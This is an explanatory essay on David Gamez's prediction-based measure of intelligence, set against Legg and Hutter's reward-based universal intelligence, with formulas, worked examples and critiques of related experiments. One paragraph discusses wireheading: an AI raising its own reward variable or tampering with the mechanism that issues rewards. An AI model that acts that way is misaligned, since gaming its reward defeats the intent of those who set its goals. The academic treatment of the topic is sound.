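# David Gamez's prediction-based measure of intelligence and the universal measures it challenges

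## What was Gamez trying to measure, and why did existing tests not suffice?

In 2021 David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University in London, proposed a single measure of intelligence for humans, animals and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The measure, which *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Gamez, 2021) calls P, scores a system by how accurately it predicts its own future internal states, such as its sensor readings. A measure meant to apply to any system is called universal. The best-known earlier universal measure, from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), scores an agent by the rewards it earns across all computable environments.

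Gamez came to the subject from the study of consciousness. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. David Gamez*, he holds two doctorates from the University of Essex, in philosophy and computing, and spent three years at the University of Sussex's centre for consciousness science before joining Middlesex University in 2015. His Middlesex staff page, *Dr David Gamez*, lists him as an executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, which published the 2021 paper.

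In humans, high intelligence and a rich conscious life occur together, and Gamez wanted to know how the two relate. He doubts that they are necessarily linked. He argues that engineers could match a person's test scores using silicon chips instead of neurons, and that the resulting machine would probably not have the person's consciousness. This is a guess about a hypothetical machine, and in a 2020 paper, *The relationships between intelligence and consciousness in natural and artificial systems*, he concluded that nobody can study the relationship systematically without accurate measurements of both. He had already worked on measuring consciousness, which he thinks requires mathematical theories that map physical states to conscious ones. P was meant to measure intelligence. In *Intelligence and consciousness in natural and artificial systems*, Gamez (2023) set out the order of work: measure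 intelligence, measure consciousness, then look for correlations.

The consciousness half is still unsettled. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, describe a field of competing theories whose proponents often talk past each other. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) disputes an argument by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious however intelligent it becomes. Fleming objects that their notion of intelligence covers the performance of any function, so every ability a researcher measures in a machine counts as more intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness. Part of this dispute is about what counts as intelligence, which has no agreed definition. Gamez (2025) also complains about the lack of a definition in *P*, a preprint that revises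 the measure, and adds that nobody has a practical way to compare humans, animals and AIs on one ratio scale. A ratio scale has a true zero, so one quantity can be twice another, as with mass.

### Why IQ works for people

Psychologists measure human intelligence indirectly. They give people a battery of tests, nowadays mostly verbal reasoning, spatial manipulation and mathematics, and compare each result with those of a sample of the population. If the sample has mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the scores spread), a person who scores x has

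IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − μ) / σ

Someone one and a half standard deviations above the mean has an IQ of 122.5. This number is a rank within a population, and Gamez stresses that it does not correspond to a property of the individual. The same answers would give a different IQ if compared with a different sample. IQ is also not a ratio scale, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

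In 1904 Charles Spearman discovered the regularity behind the total score, which is that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on the others, even when the skills look unrelated. Statisticians can extract from these correlations a common factor, which Spearman called *g*, for general intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 studies. Every study contained a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance, sometimes more. When the same people take two different batteries of varied tests, the two *g* factors correlate highly, so *g* does not depend on one particular set of questions. The cause of *g* is unknown.

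Gamez takes a second distinction, between crystallized and fluid intelligence, from the psychologist Raymond Cattell. Crystallized intelligence is a stored ability to solve problems, made up of remembered facts and rules of thumb, such as a memorised sequence for moving one coloured face of a Rubik's cube. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems that are new to a person, such as an unfamiliar puzzle that resembles the cube. The two age differently. Average vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady from young adulthood into old age, as Deary and colleagues note, while processing speed and abstract reasoning decline. Gamez later used both words, with different meanings, for parts of P.

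None of this shows that the tests measure intelligence and not just skill at taking tests. Gamez supports them by pointing out that high scorers are more likely to earn advanced degrees and enter fields such as science, achievements that people already regard as signs of intelligence. He says that if someone with top grades, a first from MIT and groundbreaking physics papers scored low, we would blame the test. There is good evidence for such links. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16, and moderate correlations with how well people learn and perform a job. School examinations are similar to intelligence tests, which partly explains the first correlation but less easily explains the link with work.

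### Pigeons and octopuses

One of Gamez's two arguments against extending this method to animals is that the test would become an ad hoc collection of tasks. A comparison of humans with pigeons might test both on mathematics and spatial reasoning, but pigeons are better at mapping their surroundings and finding their way through them, so perhaps the test should include navigation too. Each new species would add its own speciality, and each would do well on the tasks that suit it. The total score would then depend mostly on which tasks the designers had chosen.

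Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, gave 22 pigeons a battery of tests on learning to pair pictures, adapting when the rewarded choice switched, remembering a stimulus over a delay, and reacting quickly. When they included reaction time in the analysis, they found two components and no general factor. Without it, all the remaining measures loaded positively on one component, which explained about 45% of the variance, though picture-pairing loaded weakly. They acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

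Even if the result holds up, it only ranks pigeons against other pigeons. Flaim and Blaisdell also report evidence that supports Gamez's view on comparing species. In mice and birds, performance at learning which simple cue brings a reward correlates with the *g*-like factor. But an early study of children found no relation between such a task and IQ, and in people only harder versions show a relation. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that novelty explains the difference, because a laboratory task that is routine for a schoolchild may be very strange to a mouse. The same task can therefore measure different things in different species, so giving them the same tests does not put their scores on a common scale.

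Gamez also argues that intelligence tests are hard to validate for nonhuman animals. An octopus has no academic or scientific achievements to compare with its test score, so it is unclear what could show that the score reflects intelligence and not merely the ability to do the test. He considers using mating success for this comparison but rejects it, arguing that it does not correlate with intelligence in humans.

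Biologists have looked for outside checks of roughly this kind, with conflicting results. Female Australian magpies with better general cognitive performance raise more young to independence, according to *Does trappability and self-selection influence cognitive performance?*. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, found the opposite in southern pied babblers, where better performers fledged fewer young. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 211 relationships between cognition and fitness from 45 studies of 26 species, and more than 70% were not statistically significant. Gamez is right that biologists don't have an outside check that works across species, but he overstates the case if he means that none is conceivable.

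His objection also applies to P. If nothing an octopus achieves in its life can confirm its score on a test battery, nothing it achieves can confirm its prediction score either. Gamez therefore has to defend the measure with an argument about what intelligence is.

### Machines and the human benchmark

The usual alternative for AI is to take humans as the standard and rank machines by how closely they match us. Gamez calls all such comparisons "Turing testing", which is broader than Alan Turing's original test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. He also applies the term to simplified human tests given to animals.

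One of his objections is that tasks can become too easy to distinguish between machines. Machines might some day master Go so completely that it is as easy for them as noughts and crosses is for us. Every machine would then get the same perfect score, and the test would show only that all of them are superhuman at Go. This problem arises when the set of tasks is fixed, and designers can respond by adding harder ones, at least while people can still write and mark them.

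Gamez considers it a more serious problem that a human benchmark misses abilities that humans lack. A computer might be far more intelligent than any person at finding patterns in biological data and still fail a Raven's matrix, a pattern-completion puzzle common in IQ tests. He thinks it would be extremely anthropocentric to call the computer unintelligent for that reason.

A high score on a human test can also mislead. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on IQ tests. IQ is informative in humans because a person who does well on the test can usually do many other things, but these programs could not. Gamez wrote in 2021 that none of the AI systems he listed could understand a test written for humans. Language models have since made that remark out of date, but their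 scores are still hard to interpret. An article excerpted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* argues that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived in a form "both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". If so, a machine's matching humans on one task is weak evidence that it will match them on another.

Legg and Hutter started from much the same dissatisfaction with existing tests. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they judged human tests clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm, and looked for something more fundamental to measure. They chose the achievement of goals, whereas Gamez chose prediction.

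### Why prediction?

His choice owes much to a change in theories of the brain. In older models, such as David Marr's, sensory information flows upwards. Low layers of the visual system detect simple features such as edges, and higher layers assemble them into hands, faces and people. In predictive theories, information also flows downwards. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, which compares the prediction with its actual activity and sends only the error back up. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) summarises this view as the claim that all cognition serves the single aim of keeping average prediction error low.

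The predictions are usually probabilities. Gamez's example is a shopper who estimates from experience how likely a shop is to have pasta, and lowers the estimate when people start stockpiling in a pandemic. Researchers who work on the "Bayesian brain" study how well such probabilities in the brain match the real frequencies of events.

Gamez used these ideas before he had a measure, in a 2019 commentary called *The intelligence of sheep*, which contrasted predictive intelligence in sheep with automatic behaviour that needs no intelligence. In 2021 he wrote, "There is little evidence for Bayesian and predictive theories of the brain," though he finds them consistent with subjective experience and a good match for what is known about the brain, including its surplus of top-down connections. He infers that if the theories are even partly true, a brain's predictive ability should correlate strongly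 with its intelligence.

Even if all brains predict, differences in intelligence between people could come from something else, such as memory. To support his argument, Gamez would need evidence that people who predict better also score higher on *g*, and he gives none.

Some of Gamez's reasons for linking intelligence to prediction do not depend on neuroscience. In *Prediction and Intelligence*, an undated talk abstract, he observes that spatial, mathematical and verbal reasoning all require prediction, and that success in an environment depends on foreseeing what one's actions will do there. The idea extends naturally to machine-learning systems, which often express their outputs as probabilities. In the 2021 paper, he also imagines an agent with perfect predictive ability, which would know what would happen under every possible arrangement of its environment and could pick the plan most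 likely to succeed.

From this, Gamez hypothesizes that prediction is the most important component of natural and artificial intelligence, so an accurate measure of a system's ability to predict would be an accurate measure of its intelligence. The second claim is stronger than the first, because even if prediction is the most important component, other components could also affect how intelligent a system is.

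### Kolmogorov complexity

Some things are much easier to predict than others. A system that watches a ticking clock can be right every time, and a measure that merely counted correct predictions would rate it a genius. P therefore needs a way to say how complex something is, and so does Legg and Hutter's measure. Both use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

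K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program and U is a fixed computer or programming language that runs it. Changing U changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

The string 010101…, with "01" repeated 500 times, has 1,000 digits, but the 15-character program print("01"*500) produces all of them, so the string's complexity is low. A record of 1,000 coin tosses, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, almost certainly has no pattern that would shorten the program, which then has to contain the whole record. Exceptions are rare because there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

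No general procedure can compute K(x). Confirming that a program is the shortest one that outputs x requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Gamez instead estimates K(x) by compressing x with the kind of software that makes zip files and measuring the length of the result. This estimate can be much too high. A short program can generate the first million digits of π, but ordinary compression software compresses them no better than random digits, so a correct prediction of those digits would get a high complexity estimate.

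## What is Legg–Hutter universal intelligence, and why does Gamez reject it?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure, Υ (upsilon), turns this definition into a formula that uses Kolmogorov complexity to set how much each task counts towards an agent's score.

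An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action, which it can base on everything that has happened so far. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is to always guess one head, but a player who notices that the coins are biased may do better by switching to a different guess.

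Legg and Hutter chose rewards because nobody can explain a goal to a dog, or to many machines. A trainer gives the dog treats instead. Every agent in this framework has the same narrow goal, to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

### How the formula works

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

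Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter require the total reward in each environment to be at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. It is more common to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but this limits how far ahead an agent needs to plan. If each cycle's reward counts 0.95 times as much as the previous cycle's, rewards more than about 20 cycles away hardly matter.

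E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. It includes random environments, because a short program can output the probability that a fair coin lands heads (one half), even though no program can predict the toss.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment in bits, and each extra bit halves the weight. A 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32, and a 15-bit environment has a weight of 1/32,768. Suppose one agent expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while another expects the reverse. Together, the two environments add about 0.0281 to the first agent's score and 0.0032 to the second's. The first agent gains almost nine times as much, nearly all of it from the simple environment. However, there can be many more 15-bit environments than 5-bit ones, so complex environments can still matter collectively.

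There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. People regard 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler, and under the weights in Υ, agents that reason this way do better on average.

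A complex environment can still be easy, because it can give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns how simple a model of the world is, not how hard it is to succeed there.

Legg and Hutter cannot calculate Υ for real agents, but they can sometimes work out which of two agents would score higher. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it fails at everything except chess, which is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have been rewarded, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. A program that looks two steps ahead does even better. In one simple environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb it for none. Sliding down then earns more than five times the reward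 of resting for two cycles. An agent that considers only its next reward usually stays at the bottom.

The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a human would score, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as well, since much of the human brain is specialised for sensory information.

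### The choice of reference machine

Υ cannot be computed, because it contains the Kolmogorov complexity K and sums over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although they can check for only some of them. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed every one.

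A more serious problem is that Υ depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to define K. Switching to a machine that adds only 10 bits to an environment's complexity divides that environment's weight by 1,024. A program for chess is fairly long on most machines, but on one with a one-symbol command for setting up a chess game, chess could have a very large weight and Deep Blue could rank near the top.

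Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score almost as much as one likes. For example, a reference machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. Another machine can favour an environment that runs normally while the agent does nothing, but gives no more reward once it does something. An agent that does nothing then gets close to the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the choice part of the definition by defining an agent's intelligence relative to a particular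 weighting of environments.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural. *Universal Intelligence* had acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but predicted that the choice between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has a principled way to decide which machines are natural. One could require the machine to be simple to describe on another machine, but then the choice of that other machine matters.

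Prediction suffers less from this problem. For an ideal predictor that weights hypotheses by simplicity, changing the machine changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. But an agent that chooses actions may start out convinced that leaving its routine would be disastrous, and so may never leave it and find out that it was wrong. The advantage of predictors is in how they learn, and a score based on prediction can still depend on the machine.

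### Turning the definition into a test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test that they hoped would work for any system, biological or artificial, slow or fast. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any point and get an estimate, which improves with more time. The test adjusts its tasks to the examinee's level, uses a computable measure of complexity, and gives complex environments more influence than Υ does. The environments must also react immediately, distinguish between agents, and be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

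Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. In seven exercises, the agent moved between cells, with three cells in the first exercise and nine in the last. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around the same cells in a repeating pattern, Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. The agent had to work out which was which and predict where Good would go next. It had between 20 and 80 steps per exercise, 350 in all. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, while the program received the same information as data.

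On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did worse when the pattern was more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the scores failed to reflect the real difference between it and people and that the test was probably not general enough.

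Some features of the experiment favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best. The people had to discover the rules as they went along. Insa Cabrera (2011) reports in his master's thesis on the project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, that most did not understand the exercises until about halfway through. Some also found the colours distracting. But more time might not have helped the people overtake the program, since Q-learning learns slowly and would also have improved.

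More fundamentally, Insa Cabrera suspects that favouring simple environments leaves little room for social skills or for knowledge that builds up from one task to the next. If he is right, this problem affects Υ as well as the prototype. The experiment itself is weak evidence against Υ, because all seven exercises were versions of one game, whereas Υ covers every computable environment.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the formula. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. They discarded any that took more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle, which also dealt with programs that never stop. Longer programs are less likely to come up at random, so a plain average of an agent's rewards already favours simple environments, and nobody has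 to calculate K:

estimated Υ(π) = (1/N) × (sum of π's rewards in N randomly chosen programs)

Half of the environments had their rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would score zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, using 10,000 sampled programs for most of them. In trials of 100,000 cycles the agents ranked as expected, from random actions at the bottom, through increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning, to an approximation of AIXI at the top. In shorter trials the approximation of AIXI did less well because it learned slowly. The ranking is encouraging, though an approximation of AIXI should do well on an approximation of Υ, because AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest Υ. They did not test humans or animals. They call the choice of reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem. Small changes to their BF machine made little difference,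 but they did not try a different kind of machine.

### Beer, rocks and reward variables

Gamez grants that Υ has some intuitive plausibility. He objects that it is not practical to calculate, which Legg and Hutter accept. But most of his criticism is of goals and rewards in general, so it also applies to the practical tests. Neither Legg nor Hutter appears to have replied to him, so the answers below are ones they could give based on their 2007 text.

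Gamez observes that people find drinking beer and watching Netflix very rewarding, but these pleasures have little to do with IQ. Intelligent people also tend to choose harder goals, such as breakthroughs in AI, and may therefore receive fewer rewards. This would be a good argument against measuring intelligence by how much reward people collect in their lives, but Υ puts every agent in the same environments and rewards the same behaviour equally, so a fondness for beer would not raise anyone's score. There is still the practical problem of making people or animals care about the reward, since a bored octopus would get a low score however intelligent it was. *Universal Intelligence* mentions a similar difficulty, that an animal may fail because it has not worked out what the task is.

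Gamez also gives the example of two agents that can earn a large reward by moving a heavy rock 50 metres. Both work out how to do it, but only one is strong enough, so a reward-based measure rates that one as more intelligent. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions based on its history, and its muscles can count as part of the environment. A strong body and a weak body then belong to different environments. Both agents are scored in both environments, so two equally good planners get the same score. This answers the objection to the definition, but it is little help in testing real animals, because an examiner cannot put a pigeon's brain in a dog's body and can only try to choose tasks in which strength makes no difference.

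Gamez also worries that a machine could choose goals that it is bound to achieve. He imagines an environment that switches randomly between 0 and 1, and an agent that adopts every possible sequence of the next 1,000 digits as a goal. One of these goals will be met even if the agent does nothing. This objection works against the informal definition if "goals" means whatever the agent wants, but it fails against the formula, because rewards come from the environment and the agent gets none for adopting a goal.

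Some environments in E give the same reward whatever the agent does. They add the same amount to every agent's Υ, so they don't change the ranking, but they give even a completely passive agent a score above zero. An agent with twice the Υ of another is therefore not necessarily twice as intelligent, and Υ does not provide the ratio scale that Gamez wants.

His objection that "reward" is only a label is harder to answer. In humans, he says, a reward is a positive emotional state. A computer without emotions treats an increase in a variable called "reward" no differently from an increase in one called "punishment". Legg and Hutter do not need the machine to feel anything, since their reward is just the number that the formula adds up. But the formula assumes that the agent is trying to make this number large. Leike and Hutter point out that a twin of AIXI that minimises reward gets the lowest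 possible score, and that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. The twin understands its environments as well as AIXI does but has the opposite aim, so if intelligence means understanding, Υ badly underrates it.

Legg and Hutter would probably accept the low score. They say that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This argument is less convincing for a weather model, which pursues no goal but makes forecasts that anyone can check. Gamez's objection still holds here because he disagrees with them about what intelligence is.

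His remaining objection is that an AI system could increase its own reward variable, a form of what researchers call wireheading. Changing a variable inside the agent would not affect Υ, which counts only the rewards that the environment issues. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter say that giving an agent complete control over its rewards would make the framework "meaningless", because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever. They compare this to a person taking drugs. However, if an environment contains a way to tamper with the mechanism that issues rewards, an agent that finds it still gets the maximum score in that environment.

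Legg and Hutter also concede that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. In people the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. They say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but they include this system in the environment for simplicity. In an artificial game, the designer specifies the goal system. To apply Υ to an octopus in the sea, a researcher would have to decide what counts as a reward for it, and the score would depend on that decision.

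## How does Gamez's measure work, and has it been tested?

Because P scores predictions, a researcher can apply it to an octopus without deciding what the octopus finds rewarding. The researcher still has to decide what to check the predictions against. Gamez argues that checking them against the outside world, as one checks a forecast against the weather, becomes unfair when systems have different senses.

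Gamez imagines a Khepera (a small wheeled robot), a dog and a human in the same room. A basic Khepera has only ultrasonic distance sensors, so it can build at most a flat map of the objects at its own height. The dog perceives the room in three dimensions, with few colours but many smells. The human sees more colours and recognises a pattern on the wall as a map. If an examiner's description of the room included smells and colours, the human would lose marks for missing some of the smells and the dog for missing some of the colours. A description in terms of elementary particles would be neutral, but nobody can measure all of them accurately. He concludes that the only fair method is to compare each system's predictions with its own later internal states.

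The three would still get different scores. A dog or a human can watch a ball bounce around the room and predict its path, but the Khepera detects the ball only when it crosses the plane of the sensors, so its readings jump in ways that are hard to predict. Gamez accepts that systems with more sensors and richer representations will score higher. This is in some tension with his heavy rock example, where he criticises reward-based measures because stronger muscles can raise a system's score, since better eyes can raise its score on P.

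The agent's senses and memory also determine how many situations the test has to cover. Two states of the environment count as distinct only if they lead to different internal states in the agent. For an agent that cannot detect colour, a light that flashes red then green is the same as one that flashes green then red. An agent that can store only one digit cannot distinguish the sequence 1010 from 010. Ideally, the examiner exposes the agent to every distinct state or, in a complex environment, to a representative sample.

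### From a forecast to a score

Each prediction is a probability distribution. An agent might predict that a sensor will read 35 with probability 0.7 and 37 with probability 0.3. It can also assign probabilities to when the reading will arrive. If it gives a probability of 0.5 to three seconds from now, then its probability for a reading of 35 in three seconds is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

Gamez compares the forecast F with the distribution O that actually occurs by using the Hellinger distance:

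H(F, O) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√fᵢ − √oᵢ)² )

Here fᵢ and oᵢ are the probabilities that F and O give to the value i. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, so 1 − H measures how well they match. If the outcome was certain, this simplifies to 1 − √(1 − √f), where f is the probability the agent gave that outcome. The agent that gave 0.7 to a reading of 35 gets about 0.60 if 35 was certain. An even guess between two values gets about 0.46 if one of them was certain.

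The formula doesn't account for how far a prediction is from the actual value. If a thermometer reads 35, an agent that was certain of 36 gets zero, and so does an agent that was certain of 900. This is reasonable for categories such as "wall" and "reward" but harsh for temperature readings.

The next step adds up the matches in an environment e:

PMₑ = Σₛ Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − H(Pᵢₜ, Iᵢₜ))

The sums run over the distinct environment states s, the internal states i and the times t that the predictions refer to. Pᵢₜ is the prediction for internal state i at time t, and Iᵢₜ is the distribution that occurs. An agent that predicts each of its four sensors at each of the next three time steps, in 50 distinct states, makes 600 predictions, so its highest possible total is 600. Because the measure uses a total, not an average, an agent can increase that total by making more predictions.

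To stop easy predictions from counting too much, Gamez multiplies the total by the compressibility of the predictions:

PIₑ = (C/L) × PMₑ

L is the length of the full list of predictions and C is its length after compression. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 correct predictions that take up one byte each. It scores 100 if they compress to 100 bytes and 600 if they compress to 600 bytes. For a perfect predictor, the number of predictions cancels out, leaving the compressed length. The score of the system that watches a ticking clock therefore hardly changes if it watches for ten times as long, because it makes ten times as many correct predictions but the list compresses to almost the same length.

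Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple environments, whereas P favours complex predictions. P can do this because it covers only the environments in which somebody has tested the system, so the total stays finite. Because of this limit, a score is never final. Gamez accepts this, since the intelligent systems we know understand only some kinds of environment. People with an IQ of 180 can write scientific papers, he says, but they cannot identify patterns in large data sets.

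To combine several environments, he adds up the scores and multiplies the sum by a factor that discounts repetition:

Pc = [ K(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / (K(D₁) + K(D₂) + … + K(Dₙ)) ] × (PI₁ + PI₂ + … + PIₙ)

Each D is a string that describes an environment, and K(D) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Describing two nearly identical environments together takes hardly more space than describing one, so the factor is close to 1/2. An agent that scores 100 in each gets a Pc of about 100. If the environments are unrelated, the factor is close to 1 and the same agent gets about 200.

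The factor works well for two environments but not always for three. Suppose environments A and B are unrelated and equally complex. One agent scores 100 in A and 10 in B, and another scores 10 in A and 100 in B, so both have a Pc of 110. Now the examiner adds a near-copy of A. The factor falls to 2/3, because the three descriptions together are only about as complex as two. The first agent's Pc becomes 2/3 × 210 = 140 and the second's becomes 2/3 × 120 = 80. The agents are no longer tied, even though the examiner has learned nothing new about either of them. Pc therefore has a milder version of the problem that Gamez found in test batteries for several species.

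Finally, fluid predictive intelligence is the rate at which Pc changes:

Pf = dPc/dt

If Pc rises from 200 to 260 in ten minutes, the average Pf is 6 points per minute. A fully trained system has a Pf of zero, however well it deals with unfamiliar problems. This applies to a language model once its developer stops training it, apart from anything it picks up within a conversation. Pf is therefore closer to a speed of learning than to what psychologists call fluid intelligence. It also depends on when it is measured, since a beginner in an easy environment can have a high Pf for a few minutes and zero afterwards.

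### The maze experiment

Gamez tested the 2021 equations on a simulated agent in several mazes of walls, empty squares and rewards. The agent had four sensors, which detected what was in its own square and in the squares in front of it, to its left and to its right. It could turn left, turn right or try to jump forward, which failed if a wall was in the way. Since the agent could not enter a wall, its sensors had at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations of readings. With three actions, it had at most 162 cases to learn.

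The agent predicted what its sensors would read after each action, based on what had happened before. If it had never tried an action with its current readings, it gave every possible result the same probability.

To find the true probabilities, the program switched off the agent's learning and had it try every movement in every location. Squares that look the same to the agent can lead to different readings. For example, if jumping forward from a corridor leads to more corridor in 70% of such squares and to a junction in the rest, a forecast of 0.7 for corridor and 0.3 for junction is a perfect match. The program then switched learning back on and compared the agent's forecasts with these probabilities as the agent explored.

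Gamez plotted Pc over time, fitted a smooth curve to a moving window of the results, and took the slope at the centre of the window as Pf. He concluded that a computer can calculate both quantities in real time for small systems. According to Middlesex University, he has made the simulation available as a web page.

This shows that the calculation is feasible for a toy agent, but not that the result measures intelligence. Gamez did not compare the agent with a better or worse one, as Legg and Veness did with their six kinds of agent, or check Pc against anything else, such as how efficiently the agent found rewards. Pc could also increase partly because the agent's forecasts become more varied as it learns. An untrained agent makes many identical forecasts, which compress well, so C/L can rise along with accuracy during training. A separate plot of the prediction match would show how much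 each contributed.

The method is also hard to apply to animals, because researchers can't switch off a pigeon's learning and make it try every movement from every place. Gamez says that in most situations researchers will have to estimate Pc from limited measurements, perhaps with methods like those of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe.

The measure can also reward overconfidence when the examiner sees each event only once, and so knows what happened but not how probable it was. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the examiner compares each forecast with the single outcome that follows. An agent that honestly forecasts 0.7 gets a match of 0.60 when the event happens and 0.33 when it does not, an average of about 0.52. An agent that is always certain of the event gets 1 or 0, an average of 0.70, even though its forecasts are worse. The examiner can avoid this by grouping similar cases and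 using their frequencies, or by replacing the Hellinger distance with a logarithmic score, under which honest forecasts do best on average.

### The 2025 revision

In 2021 Gamez planned to test the measure next on a machine-learning algorithm as it learned to classify data. In the abstract of his 2025 preprint, he reports two experiments, which he says were meant to evaluate whether his revised measurement algorithm was feasible in practice. One used an agent in a virtual maze, and the other used an agent that makes predictions about time-series data (measurements taken over time). According to Gamez, they showed that the algorithm could measure the intelligence of both agents. Neither experiment involved a person or an animal, so they do not yet put humans, animals and machines on one scale.

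The abstract describes two features that make the revised measure easier to apply. The measure adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as the agent interacts with its normal environment, which is more realistic for an animal than visiting every distinct state. It also accounts for the complexity of the environment as the agent perceives it, sometimes called its umwelt. The 2021 version requires someone to write a description of each environment, although Gamez had argued that even a single room has no usable neutral description.

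Gamez's preprint also treats an AI system's ability to predict as equivalent to its ability to achieve goals, so the system's output can count as its prediction. A face-recognition program, for example, predicts the name that belongs to a photograph. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) objects that this equivalence assumes an AI built for a single goal, and doubts that it holds for systems that pursue several goals or create their own.

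The preprint also gives a reason, absent from the 2021 paper, to expect a link between prediction and IQ, though it does not report a measured correlation. In the passage that Chen quotes, Gamez notes that many intelligence tests ask people to predict the next item in a sequence of numbers or shapes. Performance on Raven's matrices, which he describes as a task of this kind, is strongly linked to general intelligence. He infers that people who predict better are likely to have higher IQs.

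### Guessing and noise

Gamez acknowledges that the 2021 formula gives credit for guessing, much as a multiple-choice test does. He suggests subtracting the match that a random forecast would get. An agent that did worse than chance would then have negative intelligence, a case he says needs more thought.

Guessing causes a bigger problem, which Gamez does not discuss, when it is combined with the factor C/L. A short calculation, which is not his, shows why. Suppose two forecasters each make 1,000 yes/no predictions. The first knows nothing and picks a random probability between 0 and 1 each time. Its average match with the outcomes is about 0.47. Random numbers hardly compress, so C/L is close to 1 and the forecaster scores about 467. The second lives in a very regular world and predicts every outcome correctly with complete certainty. Its average match is 1, but its predictions compress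 to a tenth of their length, so it scores 100, less than a quarter of the first forecaster's score.

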